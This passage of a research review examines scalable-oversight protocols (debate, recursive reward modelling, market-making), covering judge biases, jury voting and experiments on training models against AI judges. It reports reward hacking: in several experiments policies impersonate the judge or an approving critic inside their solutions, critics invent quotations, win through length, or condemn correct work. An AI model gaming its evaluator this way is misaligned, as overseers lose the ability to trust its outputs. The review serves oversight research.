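Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger models were more accurate than the people, probably because their training data included the relevant facts. Khan and colleagues had found that people were more accurate than models when the questions were about stories that the judges could not have known in advance. Neither kind of judge is better in general. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to abandon a mistaken belief.

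The study also tested model judges that started with false beliefs, supplied in the prompt. Three of these judges were less accurate after debate: Qwen2.5-7B fell from 44.7% to 13.5%, GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The prompt told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so these figures may partly measure how the models reconciled the two instructions.

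Some errors came from the order of the arguments rather than their content. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% of the time when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Running each debate in both orders exposes this bias and stops it favouring either side on average, but the judge still hasn't identified the truth if its verdict changes with the order.

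A model judge may also change its verdict when somebody disputes it. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports tests of nine model judges on 14 tasks, under different levels of pressure to reconsider. None consistently kept its verdicts or consistently changed them for the better. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar weakness under consultancy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where the consultant defended the truth only half the time. When the model started with a true general belief, talking to the consultant lowered its accuracy from 92% to 75%. When it started with a false one, its accuracy rose from 11% to 21%. It seems to have deferred to the consultant in both cases.

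### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

The style of an argument can also influence a judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four short detective stories. In each, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had blamed. Both models could use all the evidence but were not allowed to invent facts. Judges who had not read the story had to decide who was guilty.

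The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four devices:

- Anchoring uses early information to shape how the judge sees what follows.
- Verbosity makes the argument longer.
- Fallacies include false dilemmas and hasty generalisations.
- Jargon replaces plain words with technical or legal ones.

Each device appeared on the true side in some debates and on the false side in others. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a small bonus for the right answer. Overall, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), enough to raise a 50% win rate to nearly 59%.

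The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant by itself. The experiment therefore shows that the devices had an effect as a group, but not which ones worked. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, which may account for part of their apparent effect.

The way Liu and colleagues selected their debates probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. They tried each rewritten debate on six model judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on devices that had already worked on at least one model. The result may still be a realistic warning about training, because training also reinforces whatever moves the judge. Kenton and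 colleagues report that model judges are fooled when a policy is trained against them.

Second, the opponent's speeches stayed as they were in the original debate, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or restate the jargon in plain words. The experiment shows that judges were vulnerable to these devices when nobody exposed them, but not how much an alert opponent could help. Exposing a device might help, since the 88 participants who correctly said which side had used one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they answered this question after giving their verdict, so some may have found fault with a side because they had already rejected it.

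Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This difference is larger than the effect of any device, but the order never changed within a story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. The first two stories may have been easier.

People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other considerations, such as motive. Liu and colleagues suggest that checklists could direct judges to physical evidence. They have not tested this, and the difference in accuracy may arise because careful readers are more likely to cite such evidence.

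### Whether several judges are better than one

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats a human judge as a function that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Asking the same judge many times averages out random mistakes but not systematic ones, so correcting those requires another source, such as other judges.

Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds, in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, that a diverse jury may be harder for a dishonest debater to exploit. A debater chooses where to take the argument, so what matters is the worst mistake it can lead the judge into, not the judge's average accuracy.

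Suppose a judge is systematically wrong about 5% of claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any one of 20 claims. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If three judges are each wrong about 5% of claims, independently of one another, a majority of them is wrong about only 0.7% of claims, and the chance that the 20 include such a claim falls to about 14%. If all three are wrong about the same claims, the chance remains 64%.

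The idea that a majority can be right more often than its members goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785, the first of those described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If voters choose between two answers, make their mistakes independently, and are each right more than half the time, larger groups are more likely to be right. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, and in a group of seven, 71%. The effect reverses when voters are right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 35% of the time, and in a group of seven, 29%. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who began with a false belief were still right less than half the time after the debate, so a larger jury of such people would do worse.

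Model judges often fail the condition of independence. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for what is lost. If each of $K$ judges has an error rate $\epsilon$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\rho$, the variance of the combined error is

$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\,[\,1+(K-1)\bar\rho\,]$$

A panel of $K$ judges with average correlation $\bar\rho$ is equivalent to $K/[1+(K-1)\bar\rho]$ independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the panel provided about as much information as two independent votes. By the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.3 independent ones.

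*SLMJury* reports accuracy figures that are just as discouraging. The best jury of three small models correctly judged whether answers were right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, at a third of the jury's cost.

Human juries did better in the study by Carro and colleagues. The researchers formed 72 juries of three from people who had separately read the same debate, and compared each jury's majority choice before and after the debate. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% with equal votes. It rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people had more weight, the best result of any protocol in the study. After the debate, only two more juries were right with weighting than without it (47 instead of 45), so the evidence for voting is much stronger than the evidence for weighting.

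Discussion did not add to these gains. In a separate experiment, people who had read a debate talked about it for three to ten minutes. As with consultancy, they became more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

The researchers also tested panels of model judges with assigned beliefs. For panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with equal votes and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted votes. Neither gain was statistically significant, and panels of seven were not clearly better than panels of three. The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, because they were most confident in answers that agreed with their assigned belief, whether or not that belief was true. Making three copies reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

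Copies of one model tended to follow the majority. In panels of seven, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panel mixed models from different developers, those rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports the argument for diversity, but each judge in the mixed panels also had a different demographic persona, so the mix of models may not account for all of the benefit. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels, which would have been closer to the jury the theory favours.

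### The same weaknesses in the other protocols

Nobody appears to have run a comparable study of judges in recursive reward modelling or market-making, so we have to infer how these weaknesses would affect the two protocols from what each does with the judge's verdict.

In RRM, a reward model would record the judge's bias as part of what the user wants. Suppose two reports are equally good, but raters prefer the one with more jargon 58.6% of the time, matching the average shift that Liu and colleagues found. A reward model fitted in the standard way would give the report with jargon a score higher by

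$$\ln\frac{0.586}{0.414} \approx 0.35$$

More ratings would make this estimate more precise but not smaller. The policy would get higher ratings by adding jargon even if this made the report slightly worse, and every helper trained on such ratings would learn the same habit. In debate, both sides can use jargon, so some of its effect on the verdict might cancel out. RRM has no opponent to offset the jargon or point it out, unless developers assign another helper to do so.

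The two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified probably matter for RRM too. A helper that is no better than the judge at finding faults has little to add, and a judge who summarises the helper's report without checking it will pass on its mistakes. The lowest levels of an RRM tree may be safer, because the person there can repeat a calculation or look at a record, and style matters less to such checks.

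A market-maker would learn to predict the judge's biased view. If jargon moved a judge's final probability from 0.50 to 0.59, the market-maker would minimise its loss by forecasting 0.59. Once it had learned to expect such arguments, it would forecast 0.59 before the trader wrote anything, so the user would get a forecast biased by jargon they hadn't seen. A later trader could earn a reward by moving the forecast back, but only if some argument would change the judge's mind.

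Prior beliefs would be harder to correct. Among people who started with a false general belief, 44.4% chose the true statement after debate. A market-maker predicting the final choice of a judge drawn from this group would do best to give the true statement a probability of about 0.44. It would therefore favour the false statement, even if it could identify the true one.

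## What happens to the judge when models are trained against it

A judge can be accurate on ordinary work and still fail in training, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Suppose a policy writes 99% of its solutions in a plain style and gets 70% of those right. The judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The policy writes the other 1% in an authoritative style and gets only 20% of those right, but the judge accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. Overall, the judge gives the correct verdict 93% of the time.

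The authoritative style earns an average reward of 0.90 and the plain style about 0.70, so training makes the authoritative style more common. If the policy ends up using it every time, only 20% of its solutions will be right, and the judge's accuracy will be 26% even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

The usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model limits this effect without removing it. If the policy simply chooses between styles, the best mix under the penalty is

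$$\pi(s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\, e^{r(s)/\beta}$$

where $r(s)$ is the average reward for style $s$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the share of authoritative solutions rises from 1% to 38%. With $\beta = 0.02$, it rises to more than 99%. Training that keeps raising the measured reward after the real quality of the work has started to fall is called overoptimisation, and judge hacking is the form it takes when the reward comes from a judge.

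### From reward models to reasoning judges

Researchers first documented the problem in reward models and human raters. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton published scaling laws for reward model overoptimisation, and in 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that RLHF can teach a model to give people convincing but wrong answers.

AI judges that reason before giving a verdict have the same weakness. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with a separate "gold-standard" judge, while policies trained against non-reasoning judges did not. But the successful policies got their high scores by learning to write adversarial outputs that fooled the gold-standard judge and also did well on common benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. Anyone who relied on the gold-standard judge's scores would have thought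 the training had worked. To detect judge hacking, experimenters need correct answers that don't depend on another model's judgement.

### Early attempts to train debaters

Anthropic (2023) described debate training in which both the judge and the debaters learned, using questions with known answers. This could teach the judge which kinds of argument to trust, but the hardest tasks have no known answers to learn from.

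*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that debate training raised a judge's accuracy by four percentage points on questions from the reading test QuALITY. Half the time, the experimenters assigned a debater a wrong answer to defend. The result shows that trained debaters gave the judge more useful arguments, but not whether a policy that chose its own answers would have learned to choose better ones.

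Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate on the same kind of questions. They conclude that the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their results show only that small models have trouble learning this protocol, not how it works once models have learned it. The prover hardly changed during training, so it had learned very little, and in a sample debate its subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator also trained on labels from a stronger model instead of the rewards of the game.

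### Gemini against a weaker judge

The best evidence that debate can protect a judge during training comes from an August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on half of a set of competition-style mathematics problems and held out the rest for measurement. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The model being trained started slightly below this level and soon overtook it, as a new model might overtake the older one that oversees it.

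In the single-player baseline, the judge read only the policy's solution. In debate, the judge also read a critique by the same model and, in some runs, a reply from the solver. The experimenters replaced the judge with the true answers in a reference run, and otherwise used those answers only to measure results.

| Training | What decides the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
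| Single-player baseline | The judge, after reading the solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | The judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Reference run | The true answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the reference run:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

This share is a rough estimate because there were three baseline runs and four debate runs, but only one reference run. If debate's true peak were 73.69%, the lower limit of its 95% interval, the share would be 23%. The paper also reports a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but describes this figure as overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

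The experimenters tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict matches the truth, 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. In the earlier example, the coefficient would be about 0.85 for the plain style and 0 for the authoritative one. In the baseline experiment, the coefficient fell steadily while the reward kept rising, and eventually the policy's accuracy fell too. Under debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak.

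Staying at peak accuracy matters more than the two points debate gains. Developers use a judge because they have no answer key, so they can't see when accuracy starts to fall. In the baseline, they would see only a rising reward and might keep training well past the peak. Only someone with the true answers could reliably obtain the baseline's 72.6%. With debate, the exact stopping point matters much less.

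### The tricks that worked

In the baseline, the policy learned to write comments in its solutions as if they came from the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about nine letters that a boss adds one at a time to the top of a pile, from which a secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many orders are possible for the letters typed afterwards. The policy assumed that letter 9 would come first after lunch and answered 128. It added that the imaginary critic "can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the solution. The correct answer is 704. Letter 9 may already have been typed, or may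 arrive at any point in the afternoon, so if $k$ of the first seven letters remain there are $k+2$ possible orders, and

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704$$

Tricks like these also carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, the reference run's reward rose quickly on those problems but much less on new ones. Gains in reward from the judge carried over better. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the same tricks fool the judge on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. So even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could have a large effect on training.

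Under debate, the policy stopped impersonating the judge, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic pointed out genuine gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It conceded often early in training but rarely later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions.

### Weaker judges and misaligned prompts

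In further runs, the experimenters weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The policy learned to hack the weakened judge faster. One critique slowed the judge's decline, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. Training against the weakened judge with a critique and a rebuttal produced a policy almost as accurate as training against the normal judge with a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding the rebuttal made no difference.

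The extra turn helped even though the debaters argued badly. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Still, the judge seemed to focus more on the mathematics when it had both sides' arguments. A dishonest opponent may therefore still be useful, as long as the exchange draws the judge's attention to the steps that matter.

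The researchers also tested whether training would correct a solver told to give a wrong answer convincingly. The solver complied at first, and in one case wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the instruction in both the baseline and debate, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as with ordinary prompts. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge was harder to correct, and it kept inventing errors until the end of training.

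This is a mild test, because a model can easily drop an instruction that lowers its reward. The experiment did not include a model that had its own misaligned goal to protect.

Another run tested how much the critic could contribute. When trained with the true answers to say whether a solution was right, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. When its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic evidently had information that it couldn't convey to the judge, either because the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict or because its verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn from. This may partly explain why debate stayed below the reference run.

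### Critics that win by length

Debate protected the judge only after the experimenters limited the length of the critic's arguments. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, removed this advantage. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

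If the critic always wins, the solver can't learn, because every solution earns the same low reward. On these problems, the experimenters could tell that something was wrong because they knew how many solutions were right. On a research task without an answer key, the same pattern could mean that the critic was cheating or that the work really was poor.

The limit also restricts what a critic can explain. A hundred words are enough to point to one false equation, but may not be enough to explain a subtle flaw in an experiment. Developers would want longer critiques of harder work, but these give critics more room to exploit the judge. Other measures worked less well. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and asking the solver to write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy and made the later decline worse.

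### Experiments that point the other way

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which debate training made the solver more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives the same summary of that experiment. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a four-turn version, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

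In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training with best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, without changing the model. For each of 28 questions, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critique reversed this, but selecting the strongest critiques brought no measurable further gain. Rebuttals helped with programs and visual puzzles but hurt with formal proofs.

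| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment | Best-of-N experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debaters' own model | Qwen3.6-35B |
| Task | Hard competition mathematics | MATH, an easier mathematics test | Programs, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, perhaps 550 words | One to three paragraphs |
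| Solver's accuracy | Rose and stayed near its peak | Rose | Mostly rose |
| Judge | Stayed reliable for longer | Rejected more correct solutions | Harder to hack on programs and proofs |

The Gemini and Qwen experiments differ in how much the models had left to learn. Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of the problems in MATH, which may be why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that raises only real faults can win at most 5% of the time, so any further reward must come from objecting to correct work. On the harder Gemini problems, about a third of the early solutions were wrong, so the critic had far more real faults to find. The Gemini critic also had much less space to write. Without its word limit it exploited the judge too, so both experiments suggest that an unrestricted critic tends to do this.

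They also agree that a solver can improve while the judge gets worse. Suppose a harsh critic leaves the judge accepting only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are correct, the judge is right just 35% of the time, but a correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the solver can still learn. In the single-player baseline, the judge made the opposite mistake and rewarded wrong solutions, which is more damaging. The Qwen results, which come from a single set of runs, are therefore a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rely on the judge's verdicts after training than for anyone who only wants a better solver.

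The experiments disagree about whether the critic has to learn. A fixed critic provided nearly all of the benefit in the best-of-N experiment, but in preliminary Gemini runs, fixed critics did no better than the single-player baseline, and sometimes worse. The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Choosing the best of ten answers can make any particular answer at most ten times as common, so a trick that appears in one solution in 1,000 would appear in at most about 1% of the chosen ones. Reinforcement learning can spread the same trick to nearly every solution, as it did with the impersonated judge. A fixed critic may therefore be enough when the solver has been only lightly optimised against it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect tricks that spread from one question to another.

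One of its examples also shows that a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. A program had to calculate the average length of a random walk that visits every point of a network. For a walk starting at a central point with two neighbours, its formula gave 6 steps. A weak critic also got 6, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. A stronger critic gave the answer as 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The post presents this as a successful counterexample, but 4 is also wrong. The walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the second, for a total of 5. The judge had to answer in a single word, without any reasoning, so it had little opportunity to check.

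### What an equal test would need

None of these experiments compares debate with recursive reward modelling (RRM) or market-making. The single-player baseline resembles one layer of reward modelling without helpers, so debate's advantage over it isn't evidence about a judge with trained helpers. The runs with fixed critics come closer to RRM, but those critics hadn't first been trained on evaluation tasks that the judge could rate. RRM would also keep correcting the reward model with new human ratings, whereas the frozen judge received no corrections. Market-making appears to have no training results, since its largest experiment prompted models without training them.

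An equal test would start each protocol with the same policy, judge and problems, and would hide the true answers from all of them. With mathematics problems, it might look like this:

| Protocol | What trains | What the judge does | What the experimenters measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modelling | Helpers that look for wrong calculations and missing cases, then the solver | Rates the helpers' reports, then rates solutions using the reports | The solver's answers |
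| Debate | A solver and a critic | Decides whether the solution is right after hearing both | The solver's answers |
| Market-making | A market-maker that predicts the judge's final answer, and a trader rewarded for each shift in the prediction | Gives its own answer after reading the arguments | The market-maker's first prediction |

The experimenters would have to count all the computing power, including what is used to train the helpers, and limit the judge to the same amount of reading under each protocol. In the Gemini experiment, debate training was slower than the baseline, with a learning rate a quarter of the baseline's and only half of each batch spent on improving solutions. Experimenters should let the baseline use any computing power it saves. Arcadia Alignment ran a control of this kind, giving solvers as many extra thinking tokens as the debate used. Debate still did better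 on programs and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on formal proofs.

Elasky and colleagues point out that the baseline closest to an ordinary AI reward model is a judge that sees only the answer, without any argument in its defence. A second baseline, in which the solver also defends its answer, would show how much of any gain came from adding an opponent or a helper, and how much from giving the judge more information about the solution.

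Each protocol would also need the same chance to fix its problems. Debate looked unpromising until the experimenters found a suitable word limit. RRM might need penalties for helpers that miss planted faults, and market-making might need a way to stop the trader from withholding evidence. Experimenters should choose these settings on separate problems, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tune them on the real task. For the same reason, they should compare results after a fixed amount of training as well as at each protocol's peak. Several reference runs with the true answers would make estimates of the share of the gap recovered more reliable.

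Average accuracy would not show how secure each protocol was, so after training the experimenters could freeze every model but one, reward that one for getting the judge to accept wrong answers, and measure how quickly it succeeded. They should also report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected work separately, since the Gemini baseline and the Qwen critic damaged the judge in opposite ways.

Mathematics may also be poorly suited to this comparison. The Gemini judge ruled only on the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is flawed. When the critic found a real mistake in the reasoning, the judge might still have had to solve the problem to know whether the answer was wrong, which removes much of the benefit of having a critic point to a single faulty step. Programs would suit all three protocols better, because a single failing input is enough to reject a program. Research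 reports graded by experts would be closer to the work that scalable oversight is meant for, and people could judge some of them instead of a model from the same family as the policy.
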